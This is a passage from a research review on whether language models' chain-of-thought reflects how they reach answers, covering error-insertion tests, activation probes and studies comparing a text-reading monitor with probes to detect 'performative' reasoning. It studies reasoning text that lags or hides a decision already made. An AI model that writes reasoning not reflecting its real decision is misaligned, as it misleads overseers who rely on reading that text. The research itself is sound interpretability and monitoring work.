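*The Last Word Often Wins* mainly examines a more systematic problem, which is that worked solutions in standard mathematics benchmarks usually end by stating the answer. If a model copies that statement, an error test will show that only the end of the text matters, wherever the calculation takes place.

The experiment used worked solutions from GSM8K, divided into thirds. In each run it swapped the operations and altered the numbers in one third and left the others alone. It then repeated the test on solutions without the line "The answer is X". These are the accuracies for Qwen 2.5-3B, which gets only 6% right from the question alone:

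| Part corrupted | With the answer line | Without the answer line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 96% |
| First third | 98% | 94% |
| Middle third | 97% | 90% |
| Last third | 21% | 92% |

With the answer line, corrupting the last third costs 76 points. Without it, the cost is 4 points, about a nineteenth as much, and the middle becomes the most sensitive part. (The paper is inconsistent about whether the 76-point figure rests on 100 questions or 300.)

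The second column also shows that having the whole solution raises this model's score by about 90 points, yet corrupting any single third of it lowers the score by at most 6. The model must be repairing the damage or finding the same information elsewhere, as in Dalton's test with carried digits.

Several controls support the copying explanation. One paired sound or corrupted reasoning with a right or wrong answer line. When the line was right, corrupting the reasoning lowered the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B only from 100% to 95%. When the line was wrong, accuracy was 40% after sound reasoning and 2% after corrupted reasoning. The model relied mostly on the answer line, but this 38-point gap shows that it did not ignore the reasoning.

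Another control changed the position of the wrong answer. Qwen 2.5-7B followed it in 59% of cases when it came at the end of the solution, but in only 2% when it came in a header before the question, so a wrong number somewhere in the prompt is not enough to produce the effect. The effect also doesn't depend on the solution being someone else's. Qwen 2.5-3B followed a wrong last line in 69% of cases after its own reasoning and 63% after the benchmark's.

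The effect is weaker in larger models. Three models with 7 billion parameters followed the wrong last line close to 100% of the time, although the wording of the line varied between tests. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, followed it 30% of the time, and Qwen 2.5-32B did so 1% of the time. The study did not test anything larger, so it gives no direct evidence that today's largest models copy in this way.

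A model can copy an answer at the end of its reasoning without having had that answer at the beginning. In a separate test, Qwen 2.5-3B and 7B wrote their own reasoning for 200 GSM8K questions, and the experimenter forced an answer after each step. The number of questions each model could answer after the first step was equivalent to 3.5% of the number it eventually got right for the 3B model and 4.1% for the 7B. The uncertainty ranges reach 9% and 10%, but even at those values the models worked out most of their correct answers as they wrote. Inserting errors into the first or middle third of a finished solution would have suggested that the models did not need those steps.

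This undermines earlier results most where the experimenters left the text after the error unchanged, as Scalena and colleagues did when they corrupted numbers after the commitment boundary. *The Last Word Often Wins* presents its experiment as a replication of Lanham and colleagues, but Lanham and colleagues let the model rewrite everything after the error. Any answer stated at the end of the reasoning was therefore one the model wrote after seeing the error. The model may well have copied its final answer from there, but if the stated answer changed, the error or the resampling had already had an effect.

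### Right answers next to broken reasoning

A correct answer can also appear beside reasoning that doesn't support it. *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) looked for small changes to a question that would spoil a model's reasoning but leave its answer correct. The researchers inserted a few tokens into the question, or slightly shifted the vectors that represent it, and chose the changes that altered the reasoning most. A language model then judged whether the new reasoning was wrong.

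In one example, three children have 9, 5 and 2 balloons. With nonsense tokens added to the question, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 gave the correct total of 16, but then counted an extra 2 balloons and reached 18. It detected the conflict and rechecked the question.

Among questions that a model had originally answered correctly, inserted tokens produced a right answer with wrong reasoning in 3.7% to 13.7% of cases, depending on the model. Shifting the vectors did so in 5.8% to 15.2%. The inserted tokens far more often made the answer wrong, in 30% to 50% of cases. Carefully chosen tokens did only modestly better than random ones, at 14.7% versus 10.0% for Llama-3-8B on GSM8K.

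Jiang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that answers and reasoning are only loosely connected. However, they had every model answer before writing its reasoning, so the reasoning could not have influenced the answer. They also altered the question, not the reasoning. Their result is a good reason not to treat a correct answer as proof that the accompanying explanation is sound, but it doesn't show whether a model that reasons first would follow an error in its reasoning.

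### What a sound error test requires

*The Last Word Often Wins* proposes that experimenters confirm that the model does much better with the reasoning than without it, record where the text states the answer, and plant errors at the beginning, middle and end of the reasoning. The other problems need further controls, which the sum can illustrate.

Suppose the model rarely gets 517 from the question alone. The experimenter changes 333 to 363 in the model's own style, deletes everything after it, and has the model continue many times. The experimenter then counts how often the model answers 557, the number the error implies, because a change to some other number may only mean that the edit disrupted the reasoning. To see how often the answer changes by chance, the experimenter also restarts the model the same number of times from the correct 333. Open-ended answers work better than multiple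 choice, because a model that reaches a wrong result could still pick the right option from a list.

The runs that still end in 517 need to be read one by one. If the model wrote "that should be 333", it used the step and corrected it. If 333 reappears on the next line without comment, the model also corrected the error. A run is good evidence that the answer came from somewhere other than the written working only if the text carries the error through to 557 and the model still answers 517.

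## Can the answer be read from activations before reasoning starts?

A probe doesn't interrupt the model, as forced answering does, or change its text, as inserted errors do. Researchers let the model reason as usual, record its activations, and train the probe, a small classifier, to predict the model's final answer from them. If this works with activations from just before the first word of reasoning, the answer was already readable at that point.

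### How a probe works

One of the simplest probes compares two averages. Cox and colleagues built such probes for the four yes-or-no tasks from their experiment with dots, using 500 questions per task to build the probe and another 500 to test it. Every prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and they recorded the residual stream at the final colon. The colon is the same in every prompt, so any difference between questions there must have come from earlier words, through the attention heads.

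At each layer, they averaged the activations over the training questions that the model eventually answered "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted the "no" average from the "yes" average:

w = μ_yes − μ_no.

The vector w points from the typical "no" activation towards the typical "yes" activation. To score a new question with activation x, they computed the cosine similarity between x and w,

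s = (x · w) / (|x| |w|),

which is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the model answered "yes" to three training questions with activations (4, 1), (5, 3) and (3, 2), and "no" to three with activations (1, 3), (2, 5) and (0, 4). The averages are (4, 2) and (1, 4), so w = (3, −2). Now take a test question with activation (3, 1). Its dot product with w is 3 × 3 − 1 × 2 = 7, the two vectors have lengths 3.16 and 3.61, and the score is 7 ÷ 11.4 = 0.61. Here are the scores for four test questions:

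| Activation | Model's final answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | Yes | 0.61 |
| (2, 3) | Yes | 0.00 |
| (3, 4) | No | 0.06 |
| (1, 2) | No | −0.12 |

Probes are usually measured by AUC, which some papers write as AUROC. It is the chance that the probe gives a random "yes" case a higher score than a random "no" case, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The probe ranks three of the four such pairs in the table correctly and fails on the pair with scores of 0.00 and 0.06, so its AUC is 0.75.

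The labels are the model's own final answers, including the wrong ones, so the probe has to predict the model's answer rather than the correct one. Cox and colleagues also shuffled which letter stood for "yes", which prevents a probe from succeeding just because the model tends to choose the letter A. They report results from the best layer for each model and task, but they picked that layer using the same test questions, which probably inflates the results a little.

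### Questions that models can often answer at once

The table shows how well the probes did across five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and how many percentage points reasoning added to the models' accuracy on average.

| Task | AUC before reasoning, lowest to highest | Average gain from reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry (is an action acceptable?) | 0.993 to 0.998 | −0.2 points |
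| Anachronisms (does a sentence mix periods?) | 0.988 to 1.000 | 1.2 points |
| Sports Understanding (is a statement plausible?) | 0.808 to 0.961 | 9.4 points |
| Logical Deduction (does a conclusion follow?) | 0.688 to 0.878 | 9.7 points |

On the two tasks where reasoning hardly helped on average, the final answer was almost perfectly readable before the model had written anything.

Reasoning can still change answers when the AUC is 1. On Anachronisms, the probe for Qwen 2.5 7B reached 1.000, yet reasoning raised that model's accuracy by about twelve points, so it must have changed at least that share of the answers. This is possible because the AUC depends only on how the probe ranks the questions. Suppose the activations encode how out of place a sentence seems, and the model says "yes" too readily when it answers immediately but uses a stricter cut-off after reasoning. Reasoning would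 then change every answer between the two cut-offs, but the early ranking would still perfectly separate the final "yes" answers from the final "no" answers.

Cox and colleagues think the direction w represents a general concept, such as plausibility, which determines the answer once a particular question activates it. They doubt that the probes find anything as specific as "my answer is A". To see what w encodes, they fed it through the step that normally turns the last layer's vector into token probabilities. For the smallest Gemma model on Social Chemistry, "benefit" was among the top tokens in the "yes" direction, and "warning" and "nightmare" were among those in the "no" direction. Many of the other top tokens were meaningless fragments, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

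Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found similar results for a reasoning model's decision to call a software tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. They tested Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on two benchmarks. Their probe was a logistic regression, which learns a weight for each number in the activation instead of subtracting averages. Just before the first reasoning token, its AUC was above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark and above 0.90 in the fourth.

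The probe's AUC dropped noticeably about 5% of the way into the reasoning, then rose to nearly 1 by the end. Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that the drop occurs because reasoning introduces uncertainty. It could also come from the method, because the probe reads the same position in the prompt template every time before the reasoning, but may read any word 5% of the way in, where the activations partly represent that word.

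The reading taken before the reasoning agreed with the one taken at the end of it in over 80% of cases, and the late reading matched the model's actual decision almost perfectly. Two unrelated yes-or-no readings would agree about half the time, so this is well above chance. But the early reading could still be wrong in up to a fifth of cases, which is a lot if the claim is that models decide first and think afterwards. Early agreement was lower for a third model, gpt-oss-20b.

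*Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering tasks* reports that models from three families record how correct each multiple-choice option seems in their activations on the last few tokens of that option in the prompt and on the delimiter after it. These activations vary along a shared "correctness direction". If the question asks for Australia's capital and the options are Sydney and Canberra, the activations just after "Canberra" would lie further along this direction than those just after "Sydney". When the experimenters pushed the activations along it, the models made up reasoning to support the option they had been pushed towards.

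The model cannot use later text when it processes an earlier position, so the mark after the first option must be a judgement of that option alone. The model still has to compare the marks to choose an answer, and it could do that before the reasoning, during it or at the end.

### Questions that need working out

The same paper found less post-hoc reasoning on questions that involve step-by-step mathematics, and Cox and colleagues got their lowest AUCs on Logical Deduction. A typical question places an orange book to the right of a black one and a blue book to the right of both, and the model must decide whether the black book is leftmost. Cox and colleagues conclude that models work out such answers during the reasoning.

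Their task averages fit this explanation, but the results for individual models don't all fit it. On Logical Deduction, Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning, yet its answers were also the easiest to read from activations before reasoning. It gained 24 points and had an AUC of 0.878, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had an AUC of 0.688.

The smaller Gemma's low score probably has a different cause. That model was right only 62% of the time, with or without reasoning, on questions where guessing gives 50%. If many of its final answers depend on the random sampling of tokens, no probe could predict them in advance. A low AUC can therefore mean either that the answer forms late or that the model has no consistent answer.

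Gemma 2 9B's accuracy without reasoning may understate what it could work out immediately. It got only 65% right when Cox and colleagues removed all worked reasoning from the prompt, but it kept 40 of 50 correct answers when they left the worked examples in and replaced only the model's own reasoning with dots.

The clearest evidence about calculations comes from Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, who gave models small systems of equations such as

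A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?

After three worked examples, the models wrote out the steps (B = 2 + 3, B = 5, A = 1 + B, A = 1 + 5, A = 6) with close to 100% accuracy. Kudo and colleagues trained a separate probe for each variable, at every layer and position in the text, to predict the variable's value, a digit from 0 to 9. The table gives the accuracy of the best probe for Qwen2.5-7B before and after the reasoning began, over five types of problem.

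| Value | Before reasoning | During reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Stated in the question | 100% | 100% |
| One calculation away | 36% to 51% | 100% |
| Two or three calculations away | 17% to 23% | 95% to 100% |
| One calculation away, but not needed for the answer | 44% | 24% |

Before the reasoning started, probes could barely predict final answers that took two or three steps. When Kudo and colleagues repeated one type of problem on nine models, the best early probe for the two-step answer scored exactly 17.8% on five of them. The identical scores suggest that those probes found no information about the answer and always predicted the most common digit.

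The results for values one calculation away are harder to interpret. Kudo and colleagues count a value as computed only once a probe exceeds 90% accuracy, so by their standard the model had not yet computed these. But the probe picked the correct digit out of ten half of the time, which is far better than chance. The model may have computed the value in some problems and not in others, or its activations may have encoded only the value's approximate size.

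To check whether the model used this partial information, Kudo and colleagues took activations from a run on a different problem and put them in place of the originals, one equation and four layers at a time. When they did this in the question, at B = 2 + 3, the Qwen model almost always still wrote the original value of B in its reasoning. When they did it in the reasoning, at the copy of the same equation just before the result, the value often changed to the one from the other problem. The same was true of the final answer, which depended mostly on the last few equations of the reasoning and hardly at all on the question. For these problems, then, the model seems to do the sum afresh when it writes the step, whatever it had half computed earlier. (Other model families showed a weak effect from the question.)

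A model may be able to answer at once even when probes rarely find the answer in its activations. A model of this size can presumably solve the easiest problems, such as A = 1 + B with B = 2, without writing anything, yet the best early probe found A in only 36% of cases. The worked examples showed the model that it would write out every step, so it had no need to compute the result in advance. If forced to answer immediately, it might have done the sum in the few forward passes before its reply. A probe can also find an answer that the model couldn't have given at once.

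Kudo and colleagues see no conflict between their results and those of Cox and colleagues. A model can judge a sentence about sport from facts it has already learned, but it has to work out the answer to a new set of equations. Early probes also did poorly on Logical Deduction, which requires some working out too. Across the studies, the final answer can be read early on tasks the model can answer without reasoning, but much less well on tasks where it needs the steps.

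The pattern also holds within a single reasoning model. Esakkiraja and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b's decision to call a tool was strongly predictable before the reasoning started. Cox and colleagues found an AUC above 0.9 for the same model on Anachronisms, but on their other three tasks its AUC was considerably lower than that of the ordinary models. They suggest that reasoning models work out more of the answer in the text because their training rewards reasoning that leads to correct answers. That may be part of the explanation, but Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B are also reasoning models and their tool decisions were highly readable, so the kind of question must matter too.

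### What else a probe could be reading

If a probe can predict the model's answer from activations before the reasoning starts, those activations contain information about the answer. The model may not have worked anything out yet, because activations also encode the question's wording, which can be enough to predict the answer. For example, one question in Anachronisms is about a soldier at Iwo Jima who "spoke loudly into his iPhone". A classifier that detected modern gadgets would get this right without any information about when the battle took place.

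Benchmarks contain more of these giveaways than one might expect. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger showed language models only the answer options from multiple-choice questions. The models beat the score from always choosing the most common answer in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, by up to 33 percentage points.

The natural control is a text-only baseline, an equally simple classifier trained to predict the same final answers from the words of the prompt, for instance from word counts. If it did as well as the probe, the probe's success would not be evidence that the model had computed an answer. Cox and colleagues do not report such a baseline, and Esakkiraja and colleagues give none alongside their main results.

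The model's mistakes offer a partial substitute in Cox and colleagues' study. With reasoning, Qwen 2.5 1.5B got only 67% of Anachronisms right, yet the probe predicted its final answers with an AUC of 0.988. A probe that only detected whether a sentence contains an anachronism would be wrong about the model's answer on a third of the questions. If the task has equal numbers of both kinds of sentence, that probe could reach an AUC of at most about 0.8. So the actual probe must be detecting something more closely tied to how this model answers. That could still be a crude feature of the wording, such as how modern the vocabulary sounds, if the model relies on the same feature.

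This objection applies more strongly to the tool-calling results. In one of the benchmarks, the list of available tools can be empty, in which case the prompt alone is enough to predict that the model will not call one. The other benchmark combines two collections, one where a tool fits the request and one where none does. If the collections differ in style, a probe could learn to recognise the collection. Even without such differences, the text often makes it obvious whether a listed tool matches the request. This would also explain why Datta and colleagues found that forced answers almost never changed when a model had to choose a tool.

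Kudo and colleagues included an equivalent control. No expression, such as 1 + 2, appeared in both the probe's training problems and its test problems, so the probe could not succeed by memorising that "1 + 2" goes with 3. The same restriction applied before and during the reasoning, which makes the contrast between 18% before it and nearly 100% during it much more convincing.

*Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes to predict which token a model would write several positions later in ordinary text, and compared them with a baseline based only on how common each token was. The probes' accuracy fell with distance, and at eight tokens ahead they no longer clearly beat the baseline in any of the three models. Without this comparison, readers might have mistaken the remaining accuracy for evidence of planning.

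A probe can also respond to how hard the question is. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* trained probes on an 8-billion-parameter model that answers questions about future events from a set of news articles. The probes predicted whether the model's answer would turn out to be right, not which answer it would give. At the end of the prompt they reached an AUC of about 0.76, and a probe that read the activations late in the reasoning did no better.

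A model can be likely to answer correctly before it has chosen an answer, so the probe may be detecting likely success rather than a choice already made. When the articles in the prompt mentioned the right answer, the model was right 86% to 94% of the time, and otherwise only 26% to 33%. With an overall accuracy of around 37%, these rates imply that knowing only whether the articles contain the answer would give an AUC of very roughly 0.6 to 0.7. A good part of the probe's 0.76 could come from detecting that the articles offer an obvious candidate. When the experimenters removed a real article or added a fake one, a similar probe's output moved in the same direction as the model's stated confidence in 84% of cases. This fits both explanations, because removing a useful article also makes the question harder.

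Forced answers are better evidence that these forecasts form early. In a larger model from the same family, reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 points. When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it in 4% of cases and reached the same wrong answer in 72%.

In mathematics, the model may also have memorised the answers. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) warns that a probe tested on the MATH problem set may partly detect memorised answer patterns, because the problems were public before developers trained the models. A memorised answer would be available before reasoning starts, but finding one would tell us little about how the model handles a problem it has never seen.

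Finally, a probe, like a forced answer, may reveal only a first guess. If that guess usually matches the final answer, the probe can predict the final answer by reading the guess. On Social Chemistry, the models were right 79% to 90% of the time without reasoning and 81% to 89% of the time with it. Researchers could separate the guess from the final answer by testing the probe only on questions where the forced and final answers differ. They would first have to set the cut-off for "yes" on other questions, since the AUC does not depend on the cut-off. If the probe matched the forced answer, it would be reading the guess, but if it matched the final answer, the activations would contain something about the outcome that the model does not use when it has to answer at once.

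## When does the answer become readable as the reasoning is written?

A probe at the end of the prompt shows whether the answer is readable before the reasoning starts. To find out when it becomes readable after that, researchers have to probe at many points in the same piece of reasoning. Boppana and colleagues did this for two openly available reasoning models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. At each point they also checked whether the text had already revealed the answer.

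The researchers used two sets of four-option multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux is a corrected version of the MMLU exam questions and mainly tests recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, which tend to need several steps of reasoning.

### Three readings of the same text

Boppana and colleagues split each piece of reasoning into paragraphs and, after each one, predicted the model's final answer in three ways. They used a probe to predict it from the model's activations. They also made the model choose an option immediately, a method called forced answering. For the third prediction, they used a monitor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the question and the reasoning so far and named the option the model seemed likely to choose.

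The monitor's instructions were to go by the text alone without solving the question, to treat a discussion of an option as neutral unless the text leaned for or against it, and to reply "N/A" if it found no clear leaning. Without these rules, Gemini could have answered the easier questions itself, and its answers would probably have matched the model's most of the time.

The reasoning counts as performative where the probe and the forced answer are well ahead of the monitor. However, the comparison puts the monitor at a slight disadvantage, because a probe has to pick an option every time and is sometimes right by luck, while the monitor is instructed to prefer "N/A" to an early guess.

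### Why the probe reads many tokens at once

Before the reasoning began, Cox and colleagues always probed the activations at the same token, the colon at the end of the prompt. The reasoning has no equivalent position, so one reading may fall on "the" and the next on a comma. The activations at those tokens may contain little about the answer.

Boppana and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict R1's final answer on MMLU-Redux from a single token anywhere in its reasoning. The probe was right 32% of the time, compared with about 28% for guessing. An attention probe, which reads all the tokens up to a given point, was right 88% of the time.

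An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token and what to read from it. If h₁ to hₙ are the activations at the tokens so far, the weight of token j is

αⱼ = exp(q · hⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q · hₖ),

and the probe bases its prediction on the weighted sum Σⱼ αⱼVhⱼ. Training sets the vector q and the matrix V. Scalena and colleagues use a version that covers only the most recent part of the reasoning and also reads the latest token separately.

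Suppose each activation has two numbers. The first is high at tokens where the model has compared the options, and the second is positive if the model leans towards B and negative if it leans towards C. The probe has learned to weight each token by the first number and read the second. The question has just ended, and the model has written "Let me recall".

| Token | Activation | Weight |
|---|---|---|
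| ? | (3, 2) | 0.87 |
| Let | (0, 0.1) | 0.04 |
| me | (0, −0.1) | 0.04 |
| recall | (0, 0) | 0.04 |

The weighted sum of the second numbers is 1.74, which clearly favours B. A probe that reads only "recall" gets 0, which favours neither answer. The model's attention heads can also use the activations at the question mark, so an attention probe better measures the information available to the model.

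However, pooling also lets the probe make part of the choice itself. Some models seem to record how correct each option is just after reading it. An attention probe could in principle give the most weight to the option recorded as most correct, and so produce an answer before the model has compared the options.

To check whether their probes read out information or compute something extra, Boppana and colleagues trained an attention probe on random answers. It scored 28%, and they conclude that their real probes only read out information. But a probe trained on random answers has nothing to learn, so it would score at chance however much it could compute. Forced answering is better evidence because the model produces the answer itself. At the start of R1's reasoning on MMLU-Redux, the forced answer was right more often than the probe when the two disagreed.

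### How quickly the text catches up

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start of the reasoning, but the monitor could not identify the answer until later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started with much lower accuracy and improved gradually.

To put a number on this, Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the accuracies rise. They smoothed the accuracy curves, took their slopes in each 5% stretch of the reasoning, and averaged the difference

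|slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy|.

Suppose the probe is right 90% of the time throughout, and the monitor's accuracy climbs steadily from 10% to 90%. Over the full length of the reasoning, the slopes are 0 and 0.8, so the score is 0.8. If both climb from 30% to 90% together, the score is 0. Boppana and colleagues also calculated the score using forced answers instead of the probe.

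| Model and questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The score measures how fast the gap closes, not how large it is. If the probe stayed at 90% and the monitor stayed at 10%, both slopes would be 0 and the reasoning would count as genuine, even though the answer never became readable in the text. This matters for GPQA-Diamond, where the probe and the forced answers stayed ahead of the monitor as all three improved.

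R1's final answers to these harder questions could also be partly predicted at the start. At least one of the probe and the forced answer matched the final answer in 60% of cases, compared with the 44% expected from two independent blind guesses.

The results for gpt-oss-120b don't fit a simple division between easy and hard questions. Its score on GPQA-Diamond is about half its score on MMLU-Redux, though still well above zero. The probe is less reliable on GPQA-Diamond because Boppana and colleagues trained it only on MMLU-Redux. It was right 51% of the time, compared with 68% for R1's probe. But forced answering doesn't depend on that training and gives a similar result. On hard questions, then, gpt-oss-120b could still give its answer before its text revealed it.

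R1's response to a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order" is an example of performative reasoning. Directly after the prompt, the probe predicted with more than 90% confidence that R1 would choose option B. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe's confidence stayed the same throughout, although someone reading the text would have thought that R1 was still deciding.

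On MMLU-Redux, the probe was at least 90% confident in the final answer from the first step to the last in 215 of 522 pieces of R1's reasoning (41%) and in 124 of 514 pieces from gpt-oss-120b (24%).

### Smaller models

Boppana and colleagues repeated the MMLU-Redux test on four smaller models, which DeepSeek made by training Qwen2.5 models on R1's output. The table gives the accuracy of each model's best probe, averaged over the whole reasoning.

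| Model | Average probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 55% |
| 7 billion | 64% |
| 14 billion | 72% |
| 32 billion | 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion) | 88% |

The averages differ mainly because the answer became readable at different times. R1's probe was highly accurate almost immediately. Probe accuracy for the 7-billion to 32-billion-parameter models stayed level for a long time and rose late. The smallest model's probe started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half. The gap between probe and monitor was also smaller for the small models, especially in the first half, so their text was a better guide to what their activations contained.

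This is probably because the same exam questions are harder for a smaller model, which knows fewer of the answers and has to work out more of them. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues similarly found that larger models could more often give their final answer without reasoning.

The evidence for a steady trend with size is weaker than the table suggests. The curves for the three middle models were largely alike, so the trend depends mostly on the smallest model and on R1. R1 also differs from the others in its training, not just its size. The probes for the 14-billion-parameter model failed completely at most layers, possibly because their training was unstable.

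### Studies that find a late answer

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, studied a decision that seems to form late. Their model, Qwen3-8B, reads a conversation between several people and decides whether an assistant should stay silent or speak up, for instance to correct a factual mistake. They trained linear probes to predict this decision at several points and compared the probes with a text-only baseline.

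| Reading | AUC |
|---|---|
| Words of the prompt only | 0.631 |
| Activations before the reasoning | 0.664 |
| Activations 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through | 0.64 to 0.68 |
| Activations at the end of the reasoning | 0.976 |

For the first three-quarters of the reasoning, the probes did not predict the decision clearly better than the words of the prompt did. Mendi and Bent also trained a version of the model to decide without reasoning. A linear probe could read this version's decision almost perfectly at the end of the prompt, with an AUC of 0.997. For the reasoning model, the AUC at the same position was only 0.664. Since a linear probe can find a decision there, the low AUC is good evidence that the reasoning model had not yet decided.

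The readings during the reasoning are less convincing. They come from single tokens at arbitrary points, and that kind of reading failed on R1 when an attention probe succeeded. The linear probe on R1 improved slightly towards the very end, so by itself it would have suggested that R1's answers form late. Forcing answers at the same points would help, but Mendi and Bent report a comparable test only at the halfway point. Cutting the reasoning there changed 28% of the decisions, nearly always towards speaking, which this model also does almost every time when it doesn't reason.

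The probe's reading may be high at the end simply because the model has written out its reasons by then, so the conclusion is already in the text. The sample was small, at 196 cases, and the result depends on the type of prompt. Most of the probing used three-line contexts. With complete conversations, the activations before the reasoning did contain a modest signal beyond the words, though much less than at the end.

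In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict models' answers from their activations throughout the reasoning on twelve tasks. Their probe, Tele-Lens, is a small network that transforms the activation at one token and passes it through the model's own output layer to get a predicted answer. They used it on Qwen3-32B and on a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained to reason about these tasks.

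In one task, Parity, the model has to decide whether a certain digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a string of up to 100 digits. The models go through the string and keep count. After the second-last digit, Tele-Lens gave the final answer a probability of 0.51 for both models, which is no better than guessing. After the last digit, the probability jumped to 0.97 for the specially trained model and 0.94 for Qwen3-32B. In another task, the model has to decide whether a path connects two points in a network. There, the answer became readable only once the model had traced a complete path or loop.

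Parity is an extreme case, because one more matching digit reverses the answer. A probe could read the running count perfectly and still predict the final answer poorly while digits were left to count, so the flat readings don't show that the model had made no progress. They do fit Qwen3-32B's performance without reasoning, when it got 47% of the Parity questions right. That is about the same as guessing, so it had no reliable answer for a probe to find.

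Answers to questions that rely on knowledge were partly readable much earlier. Tele-Lens's accuracy rose within the first few tokens on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday situations. Without reasoning, Qwen3-32B still got 79% of MMLU questions and 78% of CommonsenseQA questions right. Accuracy hardly changed when Xu and colleagues skipped the reasoning on questions where Tele-Lens's confidence was very high at the start, which were 12% of MMLU questions and none of the Parity questions.

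Xu and colleagues call the early signal a vague gist rather than a plan, because on almost every task it gave the correct answer less often than the model did when it answered directly. They also find that even on simpler tasks the reading becomes stable only near the end, which seems to contradict the early and lasting readings from R1 on MMLU-Redux. The type of probe could explain the difference. Tele-Lens reads one token at a time and may miss information stored at other tokens, so an attention probe might have found more precise answers earlier. It would still not find an early answer on Parity, where the model couldn't give one when asked directly.

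Both studies show when an answer becomes readable. Han and colleagues treat that as a separate question from what a reading at a particular position represents.

### Question difficulty or model family?

Boppana and colleagues conclude that performative reasoning depends on how hard the task is for the model. Scalena and colleagues instead found that model family matters more than difficulty. In their experiments, the commitment boundary usually came much earlier in gemma-4-26B-A4B-it than in gpt-oss-20b.

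Part of the disagreement comes from which questions each group kept. Boppana and colleagues kept the questions that the model answered correctly without reasoning, while Scalena and colleagues dropped them. These questions are probably the main reason the reasoning on MMLU-Redux looks so performative. Removing them leaves questions that differ less in difficulty, which makes any effect of difficulty harder to detect.

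The selection of questions cannot explain differences between models on the same questions, though, and Boppana and colleagues report such a difference. The score for gpt-oss-120b is 0.215 higher than R1's on GPQA-Diamond, but only 0.018 higher on MMLU-Redux. R1's score is 0.405 lower on GPQA-Diamond than on MMLU-Redux, and the score for gpt-oss-120b is 0.208 lower. So both the model and the questions affect the score, and the gap between the two models on the hard questions in GPQA-Diamond is about as large as the gap between the two question sets for gpt-oss-120b.

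The two groups also measured different things. Scalena and colleagues give the position of the boundary as a share of the whole reasoning, so it depends on how much the model writes afterwards. Suppose two models both find their answer after 300 tokens, then one writes 300 tokens of checks and the other writes 1,700. The boundary falls at 50% for the first model and 15% for the second. Differences between families could therefore partly reflect how much each model checks its work. And if the second model states its answer at token 300 and then openly checks it, Boppana and colleagues would not call its text performative, because the reader can already see the answer.

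Scalena and colleagues allow that difficulty plays a role. On competition mathematics, the reasoning of gpt-oss-20b averaged 688 tokens when the model first favoured a different answer from its final one, compared with 306 when the first answer it favoured was also the final one. They suggest that models may reason less performatively on more complex tasks because more of the text is used to choose between candidate answers.

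To separate the two influences, researchers would have to give several model families the same questions, keep the easy ones, and sort them by how often each model is right without reasoning. The comparison of R1 with smaller related models comes closest, because the questions stay the same and only their difficulty for the model changes. In that comparison, the answer became readable latest in the model for which the questions were presumably hardest.

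## Does a readable answer mean the model has decided?

Even if a probe can predict the final answer partway through the reasoning, the model may not have decided on it yet. The probe may be detecting something else that correlates with the answer, or information that the model never uses. To check, researchers have trained probes on rival targets and changed the activations to see whether the answer changes.

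### The option about to be named

Just before a model writes "Sydney", its activations must contain the information needed to produce that word, so a probe that detects "Sydney" there may be detecting only the next word. Han and colleagues tested this by training two probes of the same kind on the same activations, one to predict which option the model would name next and the other to predict its final answer. They took the activations from the token just before the model first named a wrong option, and used only runs where it had not yet mentioned the right option but eventually chose it. The two probes therefore always had different targets.

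Their main task, DecisionDepth, consists of artificial puzzles in which the model must pick one of several candidates, for example by following a chain of rules. Each candidate appears once in the puzzle, in the same role and at a random place, so the wording doesn't reveal the answer. They also used Logical Deduction puzzles about the order of five or seven objects. These had too few suitable positions, so they had to include some where the model had already named the right answer. The table gives the accuracy of each probe, with the accuracy of guessing in brackets.

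| Model and task | Option named next | Final answer | Emission gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, DecisionDepth | 0.966 (0.234) | 0.221 (0.186) | 0.696 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DecisionDepth | 0.867 (0.244) | 0.240 (0.192) | 0.575 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Logical Deduction | 0.705 (0.211) | 0.166 (0.173) | 0.511 |

The emission gap in the last column measures how much better the probes read the next option than the final answer:

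gap = [Acc(M) − E(1/(K − 1))] − [Acc(F) − E(1/K)].

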